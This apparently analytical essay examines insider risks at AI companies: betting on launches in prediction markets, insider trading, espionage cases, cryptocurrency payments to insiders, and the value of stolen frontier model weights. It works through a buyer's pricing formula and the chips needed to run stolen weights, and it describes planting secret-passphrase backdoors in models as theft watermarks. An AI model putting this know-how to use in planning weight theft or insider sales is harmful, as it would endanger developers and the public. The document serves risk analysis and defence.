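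Other courts have been less receptive to the government's broad reading. Prosecutors had to argue that, despite rulings by two appeals courts, the Maduro contracts were swaps because they were "inherently economic" (Tupikova, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*, 2026). In November, a federal judge in Manhattan decided that the sports contracts of another exchange, Novig, were not swaps (Tupikova, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*, 2026).

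Garnett refused to dismiss Van Dyke's case and left the swap question, which could decide three of his five charges, for the trial. She also ruled that his lawyers may not present his compliance with the non-disclosure agreements as a defence. That ruling matters for employees elsewhere, because someone who bets on a launch date can truthfully say that they never told anyone the date.

A contract on an AI launch seems easier to classify as a swap than one on a football match, because a launch can have clear financial consequences. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed more than 2 per cent lower on the day OpenAI released its browser. It is harder for the prosecution to classify Spagnuolo's contracts as swaps, since few people lose money when a singer tops a search ranking.

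He makes three main arguments in his motion to dismiss, which Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes from *Wired*. He argues that his wagers were not swaps, because a definition that covered them would also cover a charity raffle or a local ping-pong match. He also says that the United States has no jurisdiction over an Italian in Zurich who used a market closed to Americans and run by a company apparently based in Panama. Finally, he argues that the search data had no commercial value to Google.

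The argument about commercial value concerns wire fraud, a separate charge that doesn't depend on whether the contracts were swaps. Prosecutors have to show a scheme to obtain money or property. Confidential business information can count as property, as the Supreme Court decided in 1987 in the case of a *Wall Street Journal* columnist whose associates traded on his articles before publication. But in 2025 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former manager at the online marketplace OpenSea who had bought digital collectibles shortly before the company featured them on its home page. The judges said the information had to have commercial value to OpenSea to be its property, and the jury had been told it didn't.

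Debevoise thinks prosecutors wrote the Spagnuolo complaint with this requirement in mind, because the complaint describes how an early leak could cost Google attention and advertising revenue. OpenAI or Anthropic could more easily make the same argument about a launch date, because companies spend heavily on the timing of a launch and a rival that learned the date could launch earlier than it had planned.

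Governments outside the United States can use different laws. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, cheating at gambling is an offence whether or not the bet is a financial contract. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people with this offence over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, a secret much like a launch date. In February 2026 Israeli prosecutors brought charges, including bribery, against a military reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets on military operations. Insiders can bet without finding a buyer for their secrets, but somebody with money to bet may still want to pay them for a tip.

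American rules have changed little despite the number of cases. In March 2026 the CFTC asked for public comments on possible new rules for prediction markets. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic member of Congress, introduced a bill in January to stop federal officials from betting on government business they have inside knowledge of, but it would not apply to staff at private companies. Polymarket has rewritten its own rules, and Grantham-Philips (2026) reports that they bar users who may have confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome.

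### Buying and selling shares

Insider trading in shares is much older, and the law on it is clearer. People may not trade a company's shares on important information the public doesn't have if they owe someone a duty not to use it that way. Employees owe this duty to their employer when they trade its shares. The Supreme Court extended the rule in 1997 in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who bought shares in the food company Pillsbury while a client of his law firm was planning to take it over. He owed Pillsbury no duty, but had deceived his firm and its client. Passing the information to a friend in return for some personal benefit is also illegal, even if the employee never trades.

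Insider trading carries a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, can also seek a civil penalty of up to three times the profit.

Anthropic's staff already had this duty before the company listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, because the law also covers shares in private companies. But employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges or approves a sale, and outsiders can rarely buy them. After a listing, an employee, a flatmate or a cousin can trade within seconds through any broker. They can also use options to profit from a fall in the price, so news of a failed training run becomes as valuable as news of a success.

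Many more facts also become risky to trade on once a company is public. While Anthropic was private, a colleague's remark about quarterly revenue or a delayed model had little immediate use to anyone outside the company. The same remark can now be material non-public information. Staff who work on large models may learn of a setback weeks before investors do, and an engineer may find it hard to judge whether a poor test result would matter to a shareholder.

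When a company lists, existing shareholders usually agree with the banks not to sell for a period, often around six months. Afterwards, staff who are likely to know the financial results usually can't trade in the weeks before they come out. Employees who have no inside information can also set up a plan to sell on fixed dates or at fixed prices, and can then sell under it whatever they learn later. The SEC requires ordinary employees to wait at least 30 days after adopting such a plan before the first sale, and directors and officers must wait longer.

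Trading in other companies' shares may tempt AI staff more, because their employers' decisions move the value of much larger businesses. On 6 October 2025 the chipmaker AMD announced a large supply deal with OpenAI, and its shares closed about 24 per cent higher. Someone who had bought $40,000 of AMD shares the day before would have made about $9,600, slightly more than the user who bet on the browser. AMD's shares are so heavily traded that a buyer could have invested many times $40,000 without noticeably moving the price. AI developers' decisions can also lower share prices. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell by about 16 per cent on 3 February 2026 after Anthropic released AI tools for legal work.

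OpenAI's staff clearly owe their employer a duty over a deal like the one with AMD, so trading on it would fall under the O'Hagan rule. The law is less settled when the secret doesn't directly concern the company whose shares the insider buys. The main precedent involves Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer, and within minutes he bought options on Incyte, a similar company not involved in the deal. Incyte's shares rose on the news and he made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024. The SEC's case rested partly on Medivation's trading policy, which barred staff from using its information to trade in other listed companies.

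An Anthropic engineer who bets against a software company because of an unreleased product would be in a similar position if Anthropic's policy is equally broad. The policy's wording can therefore help decide whether a trade is illegal or only unwelcome to the employer.

The public can't look up who bought AMD shares, but brokers must verify their customers' identities, and regulators can trace an order to a named person. After a big announcement, regulators routinely examine earlier trades and ask the companies involved for a list of everyone who knew about it beforehand. On Polymarket, anyone can see the trades, but the accounts don't show names, so an investigator has to connect an account to a person. Law firms say regulators are starting to use AI to police prediction markets, according to Law360's *Prediction Market Regulators, Bad Actors In AI Arms Race*.

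### Better forecasts and broken trust

Some economists favour letting insiders trade. Henry Manne argued in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966) that insiders move prices towards their true value sooner, and Robin Hanson has applied similar reasoning to prediction markets, whose main use is to forecast. If an OpenAI employee buys "yes" contracts on a launch, the price rises and gives everyone who looks at it a better estimate than if people with inside knowledge were excluded.

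Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much of this trading happens. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, whose work *Information Leakage at Population Scale* summarises, analysed bets worth $13.76 billion by 1.72 million Polymarket accounts in 210,322 markets. They compared how well each account did with how it would have done if the direction of its bets had been random. They found that 3.14 per cent of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, and that 1,950 accounts, about 0.1 per cent, may have traded on non-public information. Most of the people who make these markets accurate are therefore apparently just good at forecasting.

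Mitts and Ofir used a different statistical screen and estimated suspicious profits on Polymarket at about $143 million over two years, according to *ForesightFlow* (2026). That is roughly 1 per cent of the betting volume that Gómez-Cram and colleagues counted, though the two studies cover different sets of trades. Both methods infer secret knowledge from success, so neither figure is a count of crimes. They can mistake a very skilled or lucky outsider for an insider, and they miss insiders who bet little or lose.

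Evidence is mixed on whether informed trading improves forecasts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers 1.2 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to April 2026. It found larger forecasting errors in markets with more "toxic" trading, where one side seems to know more than the other. Insiders may not have caused these errors, because surprising events may be both harder to forecast and more attractive to insiders. The paper also found smaller errors in markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices, which it attributes to specialists trading in these niche markets. It warns that a common way of guessing who started a trade distorts estimates of informed trading.

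Even if insiders' bets improve the forecasts, they harm the employer. Competitors can see from the public price when a launch is coming, and may infer from a sudden jump that the date is firm. Other bettors lose money to someone with an unfair advantage and may stop betting, which would make later forecasts worse. Insiders can also change the outcome they bet on. An engineer who has bet against a launch by a certain date has a reason to find one more bug before then, and a safety team member who has bet on the launch has a reason to overlook a problem.

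However, one bet usually harms the employer much less than the theft of a training method. A competitor might infer from the market price that a model will be released by the end of the month, but not how the model works.

### What employers prohibit

OpenAI told *Wired* that its policies forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Google requires employees to accept its confidentiality and ethics policies, and prosecutors say Spagnuolo had certified that he understood them. Google placed him on leave after the charges. Both companies could discipline staff for misusing company information without waiting for a court to decide whether a bet is a swap.

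AI developers' trading policies are hard to compare in detail because private companies don't have to publish them, and OpenAI's public statements give only the general principle. Listed companies must disclose whether they have an insider trading policy and file a copy with their annual report, so investors can read Alphabet's. Anthropic's will become public with its first annual report, if not before. Until then, outsiders can't check whether it covers suppliers and competitors, or how it treats prediction markets.

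Debevoise advises companies to mention prediction markets by name and to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches, rankings and security incidents. It also recommends limiting and logging access to sensitive data before a planned release. A stricter option is to forbid all betting on the company and its products. Staff would lose little, and the employer would no longer have to prove that a particular bet relied on a secret, though it would still have to discover that the account that placed the bet belonged to an employee.

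The exchanges also impose their own penalties. In February 2026 Kalshi, a prediction market under CFTC supervision, said it had fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast about $20,000 and suspended the editor for two years over some $4,000 of trades. An AI researcher would probably lose far more through dismissal. An $8,000 profit is worth risking $1 million in unvested shares only if the chance of dismissal is below 0.8 per cent.

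### Do small bets lead to larger betrayals?

No published study has tracked whether employees who bet on company secrets later sold any. Nobody has publicly accused Spagnuolo or Van Dyke of giving information to a foreign state or a competitor, and OpenAI has not suggested that its former employee did so.

Laboratory research gives some reason to expect dishonesty to escalate. David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues reported in *The Slippery Slope* (2015) that people cheated more when the reward for cheating rose gradually than when a large reward came suddenly. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (2016), Neil Garrett, Stephanie Lazzaro and colleagues had volunteers advise a partner on how much money was in a jar. When volunteers could gain by misleading the partner, they exaggerated more as the task went on. But these experiments were very different from an engineer's decision about whether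 to sell model weights, since they involved small sums, strangers and a single session, with no risk of prison.

Spy cases also suggest that small breaches can lead to larger ones. Ames went from a supposedly harmless sale to betraying the CIA's best sources in two months, and Schultz's handler began by buying a document for $200. But the record leaves out people who crossed a line once and stopped, and there may be many more of them than people who went further.

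Employers should still take a first bet seriously. It makes the next breach feel easier, because the employee is already used to hiding something from colleagues. It can also expose the employee to blackmail. A foreign intelligence service can read Polymarket's records just as Unusual Whales did, and if it connected an account to an engineer, it could threaten to tell the employer. That would be a form of the "compromise" in MICE. No public case of this kind is known.

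Betting might also replace some sales. An employee who needs $50,000 and can win it by betting on a launch date has less reason to sell the training code, and that sale would be more dangerous for everyone. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. An employer that discovers a bet has still learned that the employee was willing to misuse its secrets for money, so it has good reason to check what else that person had access to and copied.

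## What does cryptocurrency change for people who sell secrets?

Polymarket settles its bets in cryptocurrency, and some buyers of secrets pay in it too. Cryptocurrency appeals to sellers because getting paid used to be one of the most dangerous parts of spying. The KGB had to hand its agents cash or leave it for them to collect, and the agents then had to store it, spend it or deposit it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Ames's bank deposits and spending helped to convict him, and Hanssen's wife found cash in a drawer. A foreign account was safer than keeping cash in a drawer, but the bank kept records, and the owner could not easily spend the money at home.

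A cryptocurrency is digital money that people can send to each other over the internet without a bank. Most cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, record every transfer on a public blockchain, like the one where strangers noticed the AlphaRaccoon bets. The blockchain lists addresses, which resemble account numbers, instead of names.

With cryptocurrency, a buyer in one country can pay a seller in another within minutes, without meeting them or needing a bank's approval. But one of them still has to trust the other, because a buyer who pays first may get nothing and can't reverse the transfer, and a seller who delivers first may never get paid. The seller usually also has to change the coins into ordinary money, often through an exchange that must check its customers' identities. On most blockchains, anybody can still read the record of the payment years later. A few coins hide the details from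 outsiders, but a seller who accepts them still has to trust the buyer and eventually spend the money.

### Jonathan Toebbe and a careful sale to the FBI

On 1 April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer who worked on nuclear reactors for submarines, posted a package to a foreign government. It contained a sample of restricted documents and an offer to sell more to the country's military intelligence agency. The US government had renewed his top secret clearance a week earlier. That December the FBI obtained the package from the foreign country, and an agent began writing to him, posing as a representative of that country. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), an affidavit by an FBI agent on the case, quotes the correspondence at length.

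The undercover agent first suggested that a friend could give Toebbe a gift. Toebbe refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in cryptocurrency. He feared that a buyer could record the serial numbers of cash or hide a tracking device with it, and that he would struggle to explain the cash if questioned. He also chose a coin whose transactions are harder for outsiders to see than Bitcoin's.

But the coin he chose gave him no way to check who was paying. This worried him, and he asked for a sign that the buyer was genuine. Over a holiday weekend in May 2021, the FBI placed a signal at a site in Washington associated with the foreign country, which satisfied him. The FBI paid him $10,000 in early June, $20,000 later that month and $70,000 on 28 August. He had proposed delivering everything online, but the agent insisted on physical exchanges, so the FBI could watch him leave memory cards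 at the agreed places. His wife, Diana, a teacher, acted as lookout at least once.

In July Toebbe offered the rest of his documents for about $5 million, in instalments of $100,000. He reasoned that American agents might use $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never hand over $100,000. He told the buyer that the payments so far looked like an attempt to trap him, but carried on. By the end of August the FBI had paid him $100,000 in total.

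Toebbe had also been careful at work. In one message he mentioned his training on the warning signs of an insider threat and added, "We made very sure not to display even a single one." This was his own boast, but the affidavit does not mention any colleague reporting him.

The FBI arrested the couple on 9 October 2021. Judge Gina Groh rejected their first plea agreement, under which the husband would have served 12 to 17 years and the wife three. In November 2022 she sentenced him to 232 months and his wife to 262 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*. Diana Toebbe got the longer sentence partly because she had written letters from jail urging her husband to take all the blame, West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports. The government recovered $54,300 of the FBI's money, and the judge fined him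 $45,700, the amount not recovered.

Jareh Dalke, who had worked at the National Security Agency for less than a month, made a similar mistake in 2022. He said he owed about $237,000, and he asked a supposed Russian contact for $85,000 in cryptocurrency in return for secret documents. The contact was an FBI agent, who had already paid him about $16,500 for extracts. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to almost 22 years. Thomas Cavanagh, who expected to be paid in cash, fell for the same trick in the 1980s. Cryptocurrency doesn't protect sellers from undercover agents, because the FBI can send it as easily as a foreign intelligence service can.

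### Peter Williams and the exploit broker

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, found a real buyer. He had joined Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, code that uses software flaws to break into devices, and sells them only to the US government and its close allies. Exploit brokers buy and resell such tools, often to governments. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertises for sellers and names the Russian government among its customers.

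Williams contacted Operation Zero under a false name in April 2022 and signed a contract to sell his first exploit for about $240,000. Over the next three years he sold at least eight components of Trenchant's software, each under a separate written contract. One contract, from December 2023, promised him $2 million, in line with a price that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier. Most people who sell secrets have no advertised price to help them judge what their material is worth.

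Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, based on court records, reports that Williams received a first instalment after the broker confirmed that the code worked, and was promised more if it kept working. He once agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month. The instalments protected the broker against worthless code, and both sides had a reason to deal fairly because they expected to do business again.

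Williams's contracts were worth a total of more than $4 million. He received at least $1.3 million, or about a third. Without adjusting for inflation, he still earned more from selling secrets than almost anyone in the Defense Department's payment data.

His employer, Trenchant, also paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, Zero Day later reported. Prosecutors said he wanted more money, a bigger home and more jewels, while his lawyer and family told the court he was depressed and had money troubles. He spent more than $715,000 on luxury holidays and bought 22 watches, some of them fakes. His high pay may have made the proceeds easier to overlook. Spending on that scale exposed a government official like Ames, but it looks much less strange in someone who earns over half a million dollars a year. It would also look less strange in many AI researchers.

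The theft came to light in October 2024, when Trenchant learned from the FBI that a foreign broker had some of its software. Williams had become general manager that month, and the company had him oversee its internal investigation. Trenchant dismissed one of his subordinates, who denies stealing anything, and prosecutors said that Williams stood by while this employee took the blame. Williams had himself discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. Brokers make money by reselling, and each new customer is another chance for someone to recognise the stolen tools.

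In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. At about the same time he bought a $1.5 million house in Washington with a $300,000 down payment. He met FBI agents days later and suggested how a thief might have taken the code. In August the agents confronted him with evidence, and he confessed. The FBI has not publicly explained how it connected the sales to him.

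Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had to give up the house, the watches and the money in several bank and cryptocurrency accounts, and pay $1.3 million in restitution. The judge later ordered him to pay another $10 million to his former employers. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth to the company.

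Williams received a much shorter sentence than Toebbe, mainly because they were charged under different laws. This was despite the fact that Toebbe's only paying customer was the FBI, while Williams's tools reached at least one further buyer. Toebbe pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to pass on nuclear secrets. Williams faced a maximum of ten years on each count of trade secret theft, and his lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he knew or intended that a foreign government would get the tools. Someone who sells to a broker can make that argument more easily than someone who writes to a foreign military.

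On the day of his sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that these were the first sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets foreign beneficiaries of trade secret theft. The sanctions block the broker's property under US jurisdiction and generally prohibit Americans from dealing with it. They may also make exchanges more reluctant to handle its coins, but they cannot stop a Russian company from sending cryptocurrency.

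### A state that paid in cryptocurrency

North Korea, which has stolen large amounts of cryptocurrency, has used some to pay for secrets. In April 2022, South Korean police announced that a North Korean agent had recruited an army captain and a businessman who ran a cryptocurrency exchange. DW's *S. Korea arrests businessman, army captain on spying charges* (2022) reports that the agent and the businessman had met in an online cryptocurrency community about six years earlier. They targeted the military's command and control network. The captain allegedly passed on login information and pictures, but North Korea did not get into the network. The businessman also tried to bribe another officer, who refused.

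The businessman received 700 million won, then worth about $550,000. Other reports give figures from $487,000 to $600,000, mostly because the won's exchange rate has changed. The captain received 48 million won, or about $38,000, so the businessman, who was the go-between, earned almost 15 times as much as the captain, who had the access. The South Korean courts punished the captain more heavily. He got ten years in prison and a fine of 50 million won, slightly more than he had earned, according to The Cryptonomist (2025). The businessman got four years, which Korean Law Demystified's *Crypto for Secrets* (2026) says the Supreme Court made final in November 2025.

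In this case, cryptocurrency made the payment easier to send but also gave investigators evidence of who had sent it. North Korea has almost no access to the international banking system and could hardly have sent half a million dollars to Seoul through a bank. DL News' *Crypto exchange staffer jailed for selling military secrets to North Korea* reports that investigators traced the businessman's bitcoin to North Korean wallets.

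### Criminals and competitors as buyers

Criminal gangs also recruit insiders, and they usually want access or customer records more than designs. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' names, contact details and account balances. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. According to its *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase refused, dismissed the agents and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. The company estimated that the attack could cost it up to $400 million.

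The Coinbase data theft affected more than 69,000 customers. A lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the agents in the Indian city of Indore, alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of a customer's account. It also accuses one employee of sometimes taking 200 pictures a day (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). If both figures are right and the criminals paid for every picture, she could have made $40,000 in a day, so the claims call for some caution. TaskUs says the allegations have no merit and that it found only two employees who stole data. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former agent had been arrested in India.

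Fortune (2025) blamed the agents' low wages for making them easy to bribe. Few of the contractors who do customer support and data work for AI developers can reach model weights, but some see customers' accounts or conversations, which a gang could use for fraud or extortion. Coinbase calls the bribes "cash offers" and doesn't specify how the money reached the agents, so the case is better evidence of what small bribes can buy than of how cryptocurrency helps people pay bribes.

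The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike fired an employee in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. A criminal group posted the images the following month and claimed to have broken into the company. CrowdStrike said its systems had never been compromised. According to Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone*, the hackers reportedly claimed that they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to the network. Nobody outside the group has confirmed the price, and the claim doesn't show that the insider was paid.

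In July 2025, a stranger calling himself Syndicate, who claimed to belong to the Medusa ransomware gang, offered the BBC's cyber correspondent, Joe Tidy, 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. *'You'll never need to work again'* describes how Tidy told his editors and kept the conversation going so he could report on it. According to TechNadu's *BBC Reporter Contacted by Medusa Ransomware for Insider Access*, the gang planned to demand the ransom in Bitcoin and raised his share to 25 per cent. It talked of extracting 1 per cent of the BBC's revenue, which is almost £6 billion a year, so Tidy's share would have been about £15 million.

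An offer of £15 million is more than any spy in the Defense Department's database received, but an insider would have been unlikely to collect it. The attack would have to succeed, the victim would have to pay, and the extortionists would have to keep their promise to someone who could hardly complain to the police. If each of these had a one-in-four chance, the insider would collect about once in 64 attempts, and the offer would be worth about £230,000 on average. It could still tempt someone who ignored the odds.

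An offer like this also takes the gang little effort. A KGB officer had to spend months on one possible recruit, but a criminal can send the same message to hundreds of employees and needs only one to accept. Cryptocurrency makes the offer more believable, since people in another country could use it to send the recipient a share of a ransom.

Competitors can also pay insiders in cryptocurrency. In March 2025 Rippling, which sells staff management and payroll software, sued its rival Deel and accused it of planting a spy in Rippling's Dublin office. The alleged spy, Keith O'Brien, then said in a sworn statement to an Irish court that Deel had paid him €5,000 a month for Rippling's confidential information. He said the first payment was an ordinary electronic transfer and later ones were in cryptocurrency. Deel has denied legal wrongdoing and accused Rippling of spying on it.

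Rippling found O'Brien by setting a trap, not through the payments. It suspected a leak, so it set up an internal chat channel and mentioned it in a letter to a few people connected with Deel. O'Brien looked for the channel within hours. This kind of trap works however the spy is paid, because the buyer has to tell the insider what to look for.

### How often do investigators trace the money?

Nobody has published a count of the cryptocurrency payments to insiders that investigators have traced, but there is better evidence about tracing in general. For *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn, Marjori Pomarole and colleagues made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other Bitcoin services to learn their addresses. They then used patterns in the ledger to group addresses that probably had the same owner. They concluded that criminals would struggle to cash out large sums without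 going through an exchange, and police can order an exchange to identify its customer.

Police have recovered some large sums. Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin in May 2021, and the Justice Department seized about 64 of them a month later. But investigators can trace money they can't recover. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later its chief executive said that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable, 28 per cent could no longer be traced and less than 4 per cent was frozen.

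In both of those cases the victim reported the crime and knew where the money had started. An employer whose secret has been sold may not know that anyone was paid, let alone which of millions of addresses to check. Tracing can begin only when investigators already suspect the insider or are watching the buyer's addresses. The main cases above suggest that tracing is therefore much more useful for strengthening a case than for starting one.

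| Seller | Asked for or promised | Received | How the sale came to light | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toebbe, US Navy | About $5 million more | $100,000, from the FBI | The FBI obtained his letter to a foreign government | 232 months |
| Dalke, formerly National Security Agency | $85,000 | About $16,500, from the FBI | His buyer was an FBI agent | 262 months |
| Williams, Trenchant | More than $4 million | At least $1.3 million | A foreign broker had his employer's tools | 87 months |
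| South Korean army captain | Not reported | 48 million won | Not reported | 10 years |

A traced payment did not raise the first suspicion in any of the three American cases. Even in Toebbe's case, where the FBI itself had sent the coins, the government recovered only a little over half of them, though he may have spent some of the rest.

Like the older espionage data, this record includes only sellers who were caught. Suppose employers notice one theft in five, and investigators solve nine in ten of the cases they hear about. Police would appear very successful, but 82 per cent of the thieves would not be caught. The real figures are unknown. Companies that sell tracing software have a commercial interest in stressing how much it can find, and criminals have an interest in telling recruits that payment is safe. The lack of a known case in which an insider was paid in cryptocurrency and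 escaped is therefore very weak evidence of how many there are.

Most cryptocurrency ledgers are permanent, which counts against the seller. More than five years after thieves took almost 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, the Justice Department arrested a couple over the money and seized most of it. An insider may be exposed later, when an exchange hands over its records or a buyer is arrested. This risk falls with time, because American prosecutors generally have only five years to bring charges for trade secret theft.

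How much cryptocurrency lowers an insider's overall risk depends on how much of that risk came from the payment. An engineer might have a 10 per cent chance of exposure through the buyer, 8 per cent through the copied files and 5 per cent through the payment. If the three are independent, the chance of getting caught is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95), or about 21 per cent. A perfectly untraceable payment would cut it to about 17 per cent. For the engineer in the earlier example, who had $4 million to lose, the lowest tempting offer would fall from about $2.1 million to $1.8 million.

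Those numbers are invented, and payment was a much larger part of the risk for Ames, who put his money in American banks. But most of the people in this section would have been caught even if they had been paid in gold. An AI developer can do little about how a buyer pays, but it has a much better chance of noticing the copying or hearing from an employee who has received an offer.

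## Who would buy stolen model weights or research, and what would they be worth?

The engineer in the earlier example, with $4 million to lose, would want about $2 million before selling a secret. Whether anyone would offer that much depends on what the buyer could do with the material and what alternatives it has. No sale of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so there is no known market price. An estimate has to start from what models cost, what they earn and what thieves have received for comparable secrets.

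### Cost, earnings and resale price

The cost of one training run is a poor guide to the cost of building a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that excludes all earlier experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, said that stealing the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more once talent and infrastructure are included.

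A model can earn its owner even more. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. But customers are paying for much that a thief can't offer, including quick answers from a very large number of chips, regular updates, technical support and a contract with a company they can sue.

Resale prices for other stolen technology have been a small fraction of the owner's loss, as Sinovel's offer and Peter Williams's sales to a Russian exploit broker show. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but doubts that the weights have much financial value. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and no published estimate is better supported.

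A sensible buyer would pay no more than

r × (B × t − K)

Here B is how much more the stolen model is worth to the buyer each month than the best model it could get without stealing, and t is the number of months before a free model catches up. K is the cost of using the model, including the expected cost of getting caught, and r is the chance that the goods are genuine.

Suppose the stolen model is worth an extra $10 million a month, a free model will match it in three months, K is $6 million and the buyer thinks the offer has an even chance of being real. The most the buyer should pay is 0.5 × ($30 million − $6 million), or $12 million. If the lead lasts eight months, the limit rises to $37 million. If the lead is three months but the buyer thinks the offer has only a one in ten chance of being real, the limit falls to $2.4 million, which is barely enough to tempt the engineer. These numbers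 are invented, but they show why a model that cost a billion dollars to build could sell for a few million. The cost of building it affects the limit only through what it would cost the buyer to build something similar.

Buyers will also pay less because they can't count on being the only one. A seller who still has a copy can sell it again, and no court will enforce a promise not to. The seller usually has few potential customers and no safe way to make them bid against each other, which lowers the price further.

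### What a buyer needs to run a model

A buyer needs chips, engineers and software to use stolen weights. American developers don't publish the size of their best models, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI, at roughly 3 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would take up about 3 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer would need at least 11 of them, and in practice 16, in two servers of eight. In late November one B300 cost about $7.19 an hour to rent, or about $1 million a year for 16.

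That is enough for a small group of users and well within the means of a government, a large company or a successful criminal gang. Serving the public takes vastly more. The buyer would also need software to run the model efficiently, and might have to work out details of the architecture that the file doesn't reveal. Nevo considered these obstacles minor compared with producing the weights, though they are harder for a buyer without experienced machine-learning engineers. Today's models also work as agents, and much of their usefulness depends on programs that let them search files, write code and check results. A thief who took only the weights would have to rebuild those programs.

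### Rival states

A state is the most likely buyer of weights, because it can use them in secret and doesn't need to make a profit. It could remove the model's safeguards and use it for hacking, surveillance or weapons research. Banerjee assumes that only countries already competing to build the most advanced AI would pay. Other governments may also be buyers, since using a model for hacking takes far fewer chips than training a more advanced one.

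The risks to a state are mostly diplomatic, such as sanctions. It may also get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security after a theft. Its intelligence officers are in little danger of arrest if they stay at home, but the insider who supplied them could spend decades in prison.

States can also get the weights without paying an insider. RAND's security studies sort attackers by resources. A typical operation by a leading intelligence service employs about 100 specialists for a year and costs up to $10 million, and the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these each year. A handful of top-priority operations may cost as much as $1 billion. Banerjee's $100 million is therefore more than a state would normally spend on one target, but a government that considered a model decisive could afford it.

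In practice, intelligence services have paid what it took to keep a source. The Soviet Union gave Aldrich Ames about $2.5 million for secrets that led to the loss of most of the CIA's Soviet network. A state that could pay $100 million for weights has little reason to offer that much to an engineer who would accept $3 million.

### Companies and the risk of recognition

Companies that build their own models have the chips and engineers to use stolen weights, but they also have the most to lose. In the United States, managers who knowingly bought the weights could go to prison, and the company could face ruinous damages. Dozens of its engineers would probably have to know about the purchase, and any of them might report it. A company that only wants to use a rival's model can legally buy access from the rival at low cost.

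Selling access to a stolen model would also be a bad business. Banerjee argues that a country like Russia lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices, and that a developer whose unreleased model appeared on the market would release it too and undercut the thief.

The owner could also recognise a stolen model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious service. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Yossi Adi, Carsten Baum and colleagues tested the idea by training image-recognition models to give preselected wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. The models remained almost as accurate as before, and the marks survived further training. Mistral's chief executive said that the model leaked by a customer's employee in 2024 carried a watermark.

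A model's response to a secret passphrase is better evidence of theft than answers that resemble the original model's. A model trained on another model's outputs may give similar answers even if nobody stole any weights, but it is unlikely to have learned the response to a phrase that no ordinary user would type. The method works only if the owner can question the suspected copy. It would deter a company that wanted paying customers, but would do little to deter a state that used the model only in its own offices. No developer has publicly identified a stolen frontier model this way, so nobody outside the companies knows how reliable the method would be.

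### Criminals and ideologues

Criminals could use a model to find software flaws or run frauds, or they could threaten to publish it. Extortion avoids most of the problems of running the model, because the criminals sell to the developer, which already knows what the model is worth. But a developer that pays gets only a promise that the criminals have deleted their copies. Coinbase refused to pay extortionists $20 million in 2025, and a developer might reasonably do the same. Rankiteo's figure of $25,000 for Mistral's code, if correct, suggests that the hackers didn't expect much from other buyers.

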